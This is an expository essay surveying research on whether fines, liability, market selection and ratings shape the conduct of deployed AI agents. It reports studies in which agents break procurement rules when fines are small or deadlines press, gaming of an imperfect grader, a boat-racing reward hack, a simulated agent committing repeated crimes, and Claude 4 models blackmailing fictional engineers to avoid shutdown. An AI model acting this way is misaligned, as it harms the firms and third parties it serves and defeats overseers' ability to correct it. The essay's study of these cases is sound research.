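# Market discipline, liability and reputation as influences on deployed AI agents

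## How outside incentives can reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps, such as searching a catalogue, negotiating a price and paying for an order. People and companies now let such agents buy and sell on their behalf. Training shapes how an agent behaves before anyone uses it. After it acts, a customer may leave a bad rating, a bank may reverse a payment, a court may award damages, or a client may cancel. Economists and lawyers have long studied how such consequences govern people and firms. Much less is settled about how far they also govern software and how they affect the good conduct that training has already instilled.

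### One purchase and the parties to it

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes a simulated office in which a purchasing agent has to order toner cartridges. A state regulation requires that purchases above $1,000 come from suppliers certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and takes a week, while the cheapest supplier overall charges $2,800 and delivers in two days. The agent can save its firm $2,400 by breaking the rule.

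Several parties stand to gain or lose by that choice. The user, an employee who typed the request, gets the toner sooner. The firm is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent buys; it keeps the saving and risks the fine. The operator, which configured and deployed the agent, may be the firm itself or an outside supplier of purchasing software, which could lose the contract if the firm gets into trouble. The developer trained the underlying model and earns its fee whichever cartridge the agent picks. One seller wins the order at another's expense. The bank may have to reverse the payment if the firm disputes the charge, and an insurer may cover part of a loss and raise the premium. The people whom the environmental rule protects take no part in the purchase.

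Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. For example, a purchasing agent that a marketplace supplies to a firm for free might favour the sellers who pay that marketplace, and the firm would have little way of noticing.

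Trained-in alignment means the dispositions to behave well that a model acquires in training and brings to every deployment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer Anthropic's methods for instilling them include synthetic documents about the principles the model should hold, written examples of good responses to hard questions, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in varied simulated settings. Market discipline is pressure from customers, counterparties and investors who take their business or money elsewhere. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or for a broken promise. Reputation is what others expect of a market participant based on its past conduct. Much market discipline depends on reputation, because buyers need to recognise a cheat in order to avoid it.

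### Three routes from consequence to conduct

The most direct way for an outside incentive to reach an agent is through the text it reads. If its instructions say that auditors check purchases and give the size of the fine, the agent can take this into account, as Okamoto and colleagues' agents sometimes did. The effect can appear within a single purchase, but it tends to end there. Reading about a fine does not alter the model, so the fine will not affect the next order unless the instructions or the agent's memory mention it again.

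Outside incentives can also reach an agent more slowly, when its operator or developer suffers a loss and changes the agent. An operator can remove uncertified suppliers from the agent's list, cap its spending, require a human signature or switch to another model. A developer can retrain the model, as Anthropic did after its own tests showed that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. No lawsuit or lost customer prompted that retraining, but the case shows that retraining is less certain to work than it sounds. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on roughly 10,000 examples of the model declining similar temptations, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. A company that has just paid a large fine may therefore want to fix its agent without knowing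 which change will work.

Market selection changes the mix of agents in use without changing any individual agent, because firms renew the agents that serve them well and cancel the others. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect market forces to drive which agents companies design and deploy. Developers can strengthen this effect by using commercial success as a training signal. But buyers select for what they value. A firm that no auditor ever visits will prefer the purchasing agent that saves it $2,400, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a developer selling agents that are good at holding prices above the competitive level. In such cases the harm falls on others, so the firms buying the agents have no reason to switch.

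### When a penalty is large enough

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For someone who cares only about average monetary outcomes, this reduces to a short condition. Write *G* for the gain from the breach, *p* for the probability of a penalty and *F* for its size. The penalty deters the breach when

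*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the toner purchase, *G* is $2,400. Suppose the fine is $7,200. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1,440, so the firm gains $960 on average by breaking the rule. At 40%, the expected penalty is $2,880, and the firm loses $480 on average. The firm breaks even when the chance of detection is one in three. If the fine were only $2,400, even certain detection would only cancel the saving.

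The arithmetic holds only if the firm keeps its saving when it pays the fine. If an audit also forces it to give up the $2,400, the break-even probability drops to one in four. Faster delivery raises the break-even probability, since it adds to the gain from using the uncertified supplier.

If the expected penalty is simply the probability of punishment times the fine, doubling either has the same effect. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. For AI agents, the probability may also be harder to raise than the fine. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that agents operating at great speed and scale are costly to monitor, and that some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to evaluate even for someone watching.

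### Who does the sum

In Becker's account of deterrence, the offender owns something and wants to keep it, but an AI agent normally owns nothing. Kolt argues that bonuses and fines work on human agents by appealing to their self-interest, which software arguably lacks. Developers could try to build self-interest in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents are failures of competence. If an agent misreads the certification column, a fine won't make it read more accurately.

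These objections apply most strongly to punishing the agent itself. An agent with no assets can still do Becker's calculation on someone else's behalf. If it is told to save the firm money, it may count the firm's fine as a cost, just as it counts the price of toner. The competence objection does not apply to the people in charge, because a fine for a misread column gives the operator a reason to test the agent on such columns before the next order. Selection works without anyone calculating anything, because agents that cost their owners too much in fines drop out of use.

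The calculation also differs for each party. The firm compares $2,400 with its expected fine. A developer that bears no share of the fine has an expected penalty of zero from this purchase, whatever the odds of an audit, and hears of the problem only if customers complain or leave. An operator with too little money to pay is similarly shielded. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make sure that someone has to weigh the penalty. The law could require every contracting agent to be registered to an identified person or company that answers for its actions, or it could make agents legal persons holding assets that a court can seize. They caution that few liability rules hold people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that legal personhood would need a system of agent-owned property that does not yet exist.

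### Why instructions and training leave gaps

If a developer could train an agent to act well in every situation, there would be little need for outside incentives. An argument from the economics of contracts suggests that developers can't do this. A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) observes that nobody can write such a contract, because the parties cannot imagine every contingency, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot enforce terms about facts it cannot verify. Reward functions, the numerical scores developers use to train AI systems, have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the point-scoring targets without finishing the race.

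The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover them either walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other people would hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. The law and social norms fill the gap in her contract. An instruction to buy toner at the lowest price has similar gaps, since it doesn't cover counterfeit cartridges or a supplier that is about to go bankrupt.

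*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign the right reward to each. Among developers, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list and train on every scenario in which Claude might go wrong. They attribute much of the blackmail problem to one such gap, since the great majority of the relevant training for Claude 4 was chat data without tool use.

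Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the penalties that courts and markets impose on workers look difficult to apply to AI agents. They propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and treat predicted condemnation as a loss, much as people internalise shame. Norms can fill gaps in an agent's instructions only if the agent can understand them and gives them weight. Their essay predates today's language models, which were trained on enormous amounts of writing about human norms. These models can readily explain why a person would walk around a vase instead of knocking it over, but it is harder to get them to give that norm weight while pursuing a target.

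According to the same literature, when only some parts of a job can be measured, strong incentives for those parts draw effort away from the rest, as when schools pay teachers by test scores. In a toner order, price and delivery time are easy to measure, but whether the supplier treats its waste properly is hard to measure.

### Designing the game around the agent

Some researchers focus mainly on an agent's surroundings. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose moving safety guarantees from training to institutions that operate while agents run. Their proposal centres on a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised and how evidence is kept. The designer then arranges payoffs so that compliance is an agent's best response. The paper gives three reasons for the move: models may acquire goals their developers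 did not intend, they may treat safety rules as non-binding when the rules get in the way, and agents that behave well alone may collude when they meet. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies similar thinking to the component modules of a single system, aiming to make misalignment disadvantageous as well as forbidden. Both works present their schemes as complements to training.

An agent that can hide its aims from its developer may also be able to hide a breach from an auditor, which lowers *p*. This is a difficulty for Pierucci and colleagues, because sanctions at runtime depend on detection as much as corrections in training do.

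Becker's condition also treats *p* as fixed, although inspectors respond to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that may cut corners and an "auditor" that decides whether to check. In the paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model consciously weighs rewards. In equilibrium, the auditor checks just often enough to leave the solver indifferent between cutting corners and working properly, so the audit rate equals *G* / *F*, or one third with the toner figures. Doubling the fine to $14,400 cuts the audit rate to one sixth but does not change the rate of good conduct, which depends on what the auditor gains and loses by checking. For example, an auditor who earns 10 points for a catch, loses 2 for each check and has no further penalty for a false alarm has no reason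 to check once more than 80% of the solver's work is sound.

Training does not reliably settle into that equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training proceeds. On programming tasks with a small open model, this cut hallucinated solutions by as much as 52% against their best baselines. The penalties were updates to the model's weights, so the result supports designing incentives within training more directly than it supports fines or lost customers after deployment. A public inspector with a fixed quota of audits would also not relax as the modelled auditor does.

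### Complement, replace or undermine

Outside incentives complement trained-in alignment if a well-trained agent behaves better with them than without them. They replace it if they get good behavior from an agent that has little disposition of its own to behave well. They undermine it if they weaken an agent's existing disposition to behave well.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) examines these distinctions in people. Economists usually assume that incentives and good motives are separable, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the level of the other. The paper's survey of fifty experiments found that this assumption often fails. Sometimes each strengthens the other, as when members of a group pay to fine free riders and so support a norm of cooperation. More often the incentive crowds out the motive. In one anecdotal case, the Boston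 Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days in December 2001, and firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days the following year, up from 6,432.

Researchers can test which relation holds for AI agents by comparing strongly and weakly trained models, each with and without a penalty. The invented compliance rates below show the pattern that would point to each relation.

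| Relation | Weak training, no penalty | Weak training, penalty | Strong training, no penalty | Strong training, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement, separable | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Complement, mutually strengthening | 40% | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Replace | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Undermine | 40% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

If an agent already complies every time, a penalty can't improve its compliance and can only appear useless or harmful. If the penalty has replaced the agent's original reason to comply, compliance will also fall when the penalty is removed or the chance of detection drops below the break-even point. The mere mention of a fine may undermine compliance, or the effect may grow with the size of the fine. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by comparing no fine, a token fine and a heavy one.

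Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish incentives that change how a person sees a situation from incentives that have a lasting effect on the person's preferences. A fine mentioned in a running agent's instructions can only change how the agent sees the situation. Lasting damage would have to come through the people in charge, for instance if a developer retrained its model to maximize savings net of fines, or spent less on alignment because it trusted courts and insurers to keep customers' agents from misbehaving. Detecting that damage requires testing successive versions of the model with no penalty mentioned and comparing the results.

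## Do agents respond to penalties they are told about?

The easiest way to use a penalty to influence a running agent is to mention it in the agent's instructions. Whether this helps depends on why the agent would follow the rule. Okamoto and colleagues used their toner experiment to test three explanations that economists, psychologists and lawyers have given for why people obey rules.

### Three accounts of obedience, and a daycare fine

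Deterrence theory holds that people obey when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule (Becker's condition). Obedience should then depend on the likelihood and size of the penalty, not on how the rule is worded. Legitimacy theory, developed by the psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that people obey mainly because they accept the authority behind a rule. A command from a recognised authority should then work even if nobody mentions a fine. Expressive theories of law, associated with the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams, hold that a law signals what others approve of and expect. News about how others behave should therefore change conduct even if the rule and the penalty stay the same.

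These accounts differ most clearly over weak penalties. If people only weigh costs, a small fine may have little effect, but it should not make the behaviour more common. Yet the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began to fine them for it. The explanation, as the title suggests, is that parents who had felt they ought to be on time now saw the fine as the price of being late.

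### Twelve models order toner

The agent in the toner experiment was Penny, a purchasing bot that answered colleagues in a firm's chat workspace and had instructions to look for good value. Twelve models took the role. Ten were open-weight models, which firms can download and run, and the other two were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. An employee listed five suppliers, two certified and three uncertified, and asked which to use. The uncertified suppliers were all much cheaper and faster than the certified ones and had better reviews. When the instructions did not mention the regulation, no model chose a certified supplier more than 8% of the time.

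The researchers then added the regulation in three wordings. The command version said that the state "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases of this size. The informational version said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The discretionary version added that compliance was not mandatory.

The researchers also varied what the agent was told about enforcement. Some agents were told nothing, while others were told that an audit was "unlikely but possible" with a $2,400 fine, "possible" with a $4,800 fine, or "likely" with a $7,200 fine. The agents saw no numerical probabilities. If the phrases mean 20%, 50% and 80%, as the researchers assumed, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Certification costs at least $2,400 extra, so an agent that only minimised cost would break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and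 comply under the large one.

Each model handled each of the twelve combinations 25 times. Across all combinations, the share of orders that went to certified suppliers ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted how compliant a model would be. The table gives the average over the twelve models.

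| Wording of the rule | No fine mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely | Medium fine, audit possible | Large fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Information | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Discretion | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

With the discretionary wording, compliance rose with every step in enforcement, as deterrence theory predicts, because the agents had little reason to comply without a fine. With the other two wordings, the agents often complied even without a penalty, and adding a small fine made them comply less often.

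Gemini 3 Flash showed this most clearly. It obeyed the command every time when no fine was mentioned, but only 34% of the time once the small fine was added. Compliance rose to 86% under the medium fine and returned to 100% under the large one. Across the three fines, Gemini behaved roughly as a cost-minimiser would, but a cost-minimiser would also have bought the cheap toner when no fine was mentioned, and Gemini never did.

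The effect is common but not universal. Five of the twelve models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast) stayed at 100% when the command came with the small fine. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5 fell to 96% and 93%, a difference of one or two orders. About two thirds of the average drop came from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, which fell from 100% to 48%.

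More models responded to the fine when the rule was worded as information. Kimi fell from 93% to 40%, DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 20%, and Grok from 60% to 8%, while GPT-OSS did not move. This comparison is less clean because only the version without a fine said that the legal department wanted the agent to be aware of the regulation. With 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a single combination is roughly 20 percentage points wide, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemini's fall of 66 points is far too large to be chance.

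To test whether the models treated the fine as a price, as the parents had, the researchers tried different names for the same payment. With the informational wording and a medium penalty, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the payment was called a "fine" and 28% when it was called a "charge". That fits the daycare explanation, since "charge" is a word sellers use. But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which does not fit. The evidence that compliance fell is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

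An older simulation, *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. Language models played 10,000 people with varied incomes, education and religions, each facing one decision, such as whether to shoplift from a luxury store. The simulated crime rate fell as the punishment described to the agents became more severe. When the text said that people rarely got into trouble, the rate rose well above its level when the text didn't mention punishment. In both experiments, agents broke the rule more often after reading that enforcement was weak than after reading nothing about enforcement. But a model playing a shoplifter may be reproducing what it has read about human crime, so the simulation is weaker evidence about how it would act as somebody's purchasing agent.

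### Colleagues, managers and deadlines

News about a colleague's punishment worked much better than the small fine alone. In one version of the toner request, the employee mentioned that auditors had just caught the Austin office using an uncertified supplier. This raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80% when the wording was informational and the fine was small. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, hardly responded.

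All three theories can explain the result. The news makes an audit seem more likely and suggests that other people take the rule seriously. According to the message, Austin had also paid $4,800, twice the fine in the agent's instructions, and the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind. It isn't clear from the experiment which of these details mattered. The opposite news, that Austin had broken the rule and escaped an audit, reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount only in Nemotron and Grok.

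Notes about public opinion also raised compliance substantially, though they threatened no financial penalty. Without a fine, average compliance was 69% when the agent's instructions gave only the regulation, 92% when they added a note about press coverage, and 94% when they added that local community groups were criticising firms with uncertified suppliers. Expressive theories predict this better than deterrence does, although an agent might also comply because bad publicity would hurt its firm.

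Managers could cancel much of the effect of a penalty. In another version, the procurement director had pinned a note authorising the agent to use any supplier and promising to handle compliance questions. Compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. Under the large fine, GPT-OSS, Qwen and Nemotron still chose certified suppliers at least 95% of the time, while Grok, Gemini and Gemma never did.

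A policy from the board of directors reduced compliance further, in a way that deterrence theory cannot explain. The board told departments to minimise costs, but also to count expected fines as part of the cost of a purchase. Under the large fine, using the researchers' estimate of the odds, the cheapest uncertified order would cost $8,560 on average, against $5,200 for a certified one, so the policy favoured compliance. Yet Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma complied no more than 4% of the time. They seem to have followed the general instruction to save money without calculating the expected fines.

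*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) isolates this difficulty. Models chose among several reports, some truthful and some not, under two rules for deciding when an auditor would check. Suppressing information had the highest expected payoff under one rule, and telling the truth had the highest under the other. When the models were told the expected payoff of each report, they almost always switched to the one with the higher payoff. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff. An operator that relies on deterrence may therefore have to tell the agent the expected payoff of each choice.

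Deadlines had the most consistent effect in the toner experiment. The employee wrote that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers would take too long to deliver. With the informational wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model and to zero in ten of them. An instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request" brought only Qwen back to 100%. GPT-OSS recovered to 45%, while DeepSeek stayed at zero. The test was harsh because the employee had in effect ruled out both lawful suppliers, so the agent could comply only by recommending one of them anyway. But purchasing staff do make such requests, and a fine of $2,400 gave the agents very little reason to resist.

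### When agents punish one another

The toner fines existed only as text, and no agent paid one. Games in which players lose something come closer to a real penalty. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a standard example, the public-goods game, with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 to the group. The contributor gets back less than they put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

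In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can spend one of their own tokens to take three from another player. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Among the models, that average fell at every size tested, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. People mostly punish those who contribute little. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, so the penalty gave them a reason to contribute less. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, directed its punishment at low contributors, but its contributions still fell by half a token. Teo warns that the targeting pattern was unstable and that the software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zeros.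 The models were also small and old by the standards of 2026. The result shows that a penalty system that disciplines people can fail among agents, but it is weak evidence of how a capable agent responds to a well-aimed penalty.

Greater reasoning ability does not necessarily make agents more cooperative. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who also gave models a public-goods game with costly sanctions. Conventional language models sustained contributions of 69–94%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason at length before answering, contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way towards letting others contribute instead. Because punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff, an agent that reasons carefully about its payoff may leave punishment to others too.

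### Repeat offending in a simulated town

Agents have little time to learn from a penalty in a single purchase or a short game. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) followed ten agents through two simulated days in a town where they could work, talk, vote, steal from one another, start fights and burn buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

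After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime. The median time to that next crime was one game hour, and each agent took one turn per game hour, so the typical offender committed another crime on its next turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time for another crime.

A single agent, named Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its stated reasoning it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. Punishing Anchor did not change its instructions. An operator who orders a purchasing agent to save money by any means should expect similar trouble.

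The penalties were also too small. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence in the town by intimidating another agent and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so even if every report had led to a sanction, the expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. Anchor's behaviour is therefore not evidence that agents ignore penalties that meet Becker's condition.

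The other nine agents may have been more responsive. They committed 28 crimes in the runs where proof depended on witnesses and 11 in the runs where a signed record made proof nearly certain. But in the runs with a signed record, the agents had also read that reported crimes were always proven, which may have mattered more than the proof itself. All the agents ran on one Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok model had produced the most violent town in someone else's simulation. The researchers had also helped design the record-keeping system they were testing. But they registered their plans in advance and published every run, which limits the room for selective reporting.

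### Fines that cost money, and stronger models

None of the models in the toner experiment was among the most capable available by late 2026, and stronger models might behave differently. The researchers chose mostly open-weight models because companies often prefer them for cost and data control, so the results are still relevant to real deployments.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on a longer task. Each of fifteen models ran a simulated shop that started with $80,000, bought from suppliers and sold across borders. The model had to find out which approvals each market required and obtain them before trading, and the simulation deducted fines from the shop's money for trading without them. Over ten runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged less than $100. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged $6,200 and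 DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $39,650. MiniMax M2.5 averaged $51,750, nearly two thirds of its starting capital, for about 23 violations.

Every model faced the threat of fines, so these results show how well the models complied but not whether the fines caused the compliance. Fable 5 might have obtained its approvals without that threat. The heavy fines may also reflect poor planning more than a willingness to break rules. MiniMax M2.7, a later version of the most heavily fined model, obeyed every command in the toner experiment, where the rule was one sentence in its instructions. In the shop, an agent had to discover the requirement and apply early enough. A larger fine would help only if it led the agent to check more carefully.

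A test of newer models suggests they can treat an incentive as a warning. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-6, Claude and several open-weight models as accountants auditing a client's figures. The models almost never moved towards the figure the client's management preferred, and an inducement from the client, such as a job offer, made them yield less. Human auditors tend to drift towards the client under such incentives. The profession's ethics code explicitly treats a job offer from a client as a threat to independence, so the offer may have prompted the models to apply the rule. The code gives less guidance on pressure from inside the audit firm, and GPT-6 and Claude responded differently when a superior hinted at promotion.

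An agent could treat the auditors' reward for misconduct, or the toner buyers' penalty for it, as a payoff to weigh or as a sign of what the rules demand. It may take a weak fine to mean that it can afford to break the rule, and a suspicious job offer to mean that somebody is trying to corrupt the audit. The obvious next test would vary the fine for frontier models over a long task in which they actually pay it, but nobody has published one yet.

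### Penalties that change the model

A penalty can have a more lasting effect if it is applied during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to earn high scores from an imperfect automatic grader. They audited randomly chosen answers with a better grader. If the original score was too high by more than a set tolerance, they deducted a fine in proportion to the excess. They reduced the rate of the fine proportionally as audits became more likely: 50 points per point of excess with a 2% chance of an audit, 20 with a 5% chance, and 5 with a 20% chance.

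These three schemes did not work equally well, although each has an expected fine of one point per point of excess and they are therefore equivalent under Becker's condition. Independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% with rare, severe audits and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones.

Criminologists have likewise found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, but the cause here seems different. When fines are rare and very large, a few punished answers dominate each update to the model, which makes the training signal more erratic than it is with frequent small fines. The audited model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest models.

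The researchers also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that the original grader scored much higher than a second grader did. Slightly more answers than expected then fell just below the audit threshold. The excess was too small to rule out chance, but it resembles a pattern among taxpayers, who report incomes just under a limit that would bring closer scrutiny.

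## Ratings and the value of a good name

Fines depend on an inspector finding the breach, while online marketplaces leave much of that work to customers. After a sale, the buyer rates the seller and the site shows the rating to later buyers, who pay less or go elsewhere if the seller's record looks poor. A seller who cheats therefore loses some future income. This threat works even between strangers who will never deal with each other again, because later buyers can read what earlier buyers reported.

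Ratings cover only what buyers notice and care about. In the toner experiment, the uncertified suppliers had better reviews than the certified ones, and a purchasing agent that followed the reviews would have broken the law.

### What a good name earned on eBay

On eBay in the early 2000s, buyers could mark a seller +1, 0 or −1 after an auction. Each listing showed the seller's net score, the number of users who had left praise minus the number who had complained. Many researchers compared the prices that sellers with different scores received, with mixed results. Such comparisons do not isolate the effect of the score, because an experienced seller may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods.

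Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author of the paper, had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and made 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his established name and which under a new one. The two lots had the same starting price and went on sale in different weeks, and buyers got the same service from every account.

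The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the premium is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of the premium may come from personal experience. Swanson's previous customers made up a larger share of bidders on his established account than on the new ones, and they may have trusted him whatever his score.

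In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two complaints that an item was not as described. Over 35 pairs of lots, these accounts sold 40% and similar accounts without complaints sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nor did the complaints appear to lower prices. Yet early complaints do predict trouble. In a sample of eBay sales from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings drew a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales if their record was clean and on 2.5% if it had one earlier blemish.

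The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and never clicked through to the comments. An AI agent that shops for its user could read every seller's full record in seconds, so complaints may matter more as agents do more of the buying.

### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction. A typical seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and those who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

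These patterns fit the idea that sellers take care because they have a good name to lose. Once a complaint has damaged a seller's record, the seller has less to protect and may take less care. A seller who is about to leave has no future sales at stake. But the study was observational, so other explanations are possible. For example, a seller who falls ill may ship late, collect complaints and then close the shop without deciding to cheat.

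The same incentive applies when an operator plans to retire an AI agent next week. The agent may not know this, but the operator can change its instructions and use up its good reputation before switching it off.

### When nearly everyone has five stars

Ratings can also become less effective because nearly all of them are excellent. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers collected ratings for properties worldwide and found that 94% of Airbnb properties averaged at least 4.5 stars out of 5 in 2015, and 91% did in 2018. The mean was 4.7 stars, compared with 3.8 for hotels on TripAdvisor.

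This gap does not prove that Airbnb guests exaggerate. Holiday homes on TripAdvisor, which resemble Airbnb properties more than hotels do, averaged 4.6 stars in 2015. When Zervas and colleagues compared about 2,000 properties listed on both sites, 14% more of them had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, so a property's rank depended heavily on which site's guests had rated it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites evidence that much of the rise in online ratings generally reflects laxer standards instead of better service.

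Hosts and guests on Airbnb rate each other, so fear of retaliation was one suspected cause of high ratings. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz studied an experiment in which Airbnb hid each side's review until both had submitted one (*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, 2018). Zervas and colleagues report that the change had no major effect on scores.

The silence of dissatisfied guests is another suspected cause of inflated ratings. In an experiment that Fradkin and Holtz analysed, Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing properties that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, as one would expect if unhappy guests usually say nothing. But they did not change the number of nights sold or improve the quality of hosts' transactions.

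Compressed ratings can still identify bad sellers if buyers read them closely. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, but this helps buyers only if the seller keeps the same name for that long.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

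When new identities are easy to get, a participant can easily drop a bad name and return under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round some players leave, and new ones take their places.

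If names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. This rule fails when players can freely take new names, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheats. In theory that threat keeps everyone honest, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would end cooperation for everyone.

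A more robust convention makes newcomers "pay their dues": they cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Players who start again under a new name then lose enough points that nobody wants to abandon a good name. If 10% of players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff per round falls from 1 point to about 0.95.

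Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers are treated worse than established players. If newcomers were treated equally well, cheats would profit by starting again under a new name. Honest newcomers get the same bad treatment because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

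An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, but no single fee works well when participants differ in wealth. A fee high enough to deter a rich company from discarding names could keep a small company out of the market.

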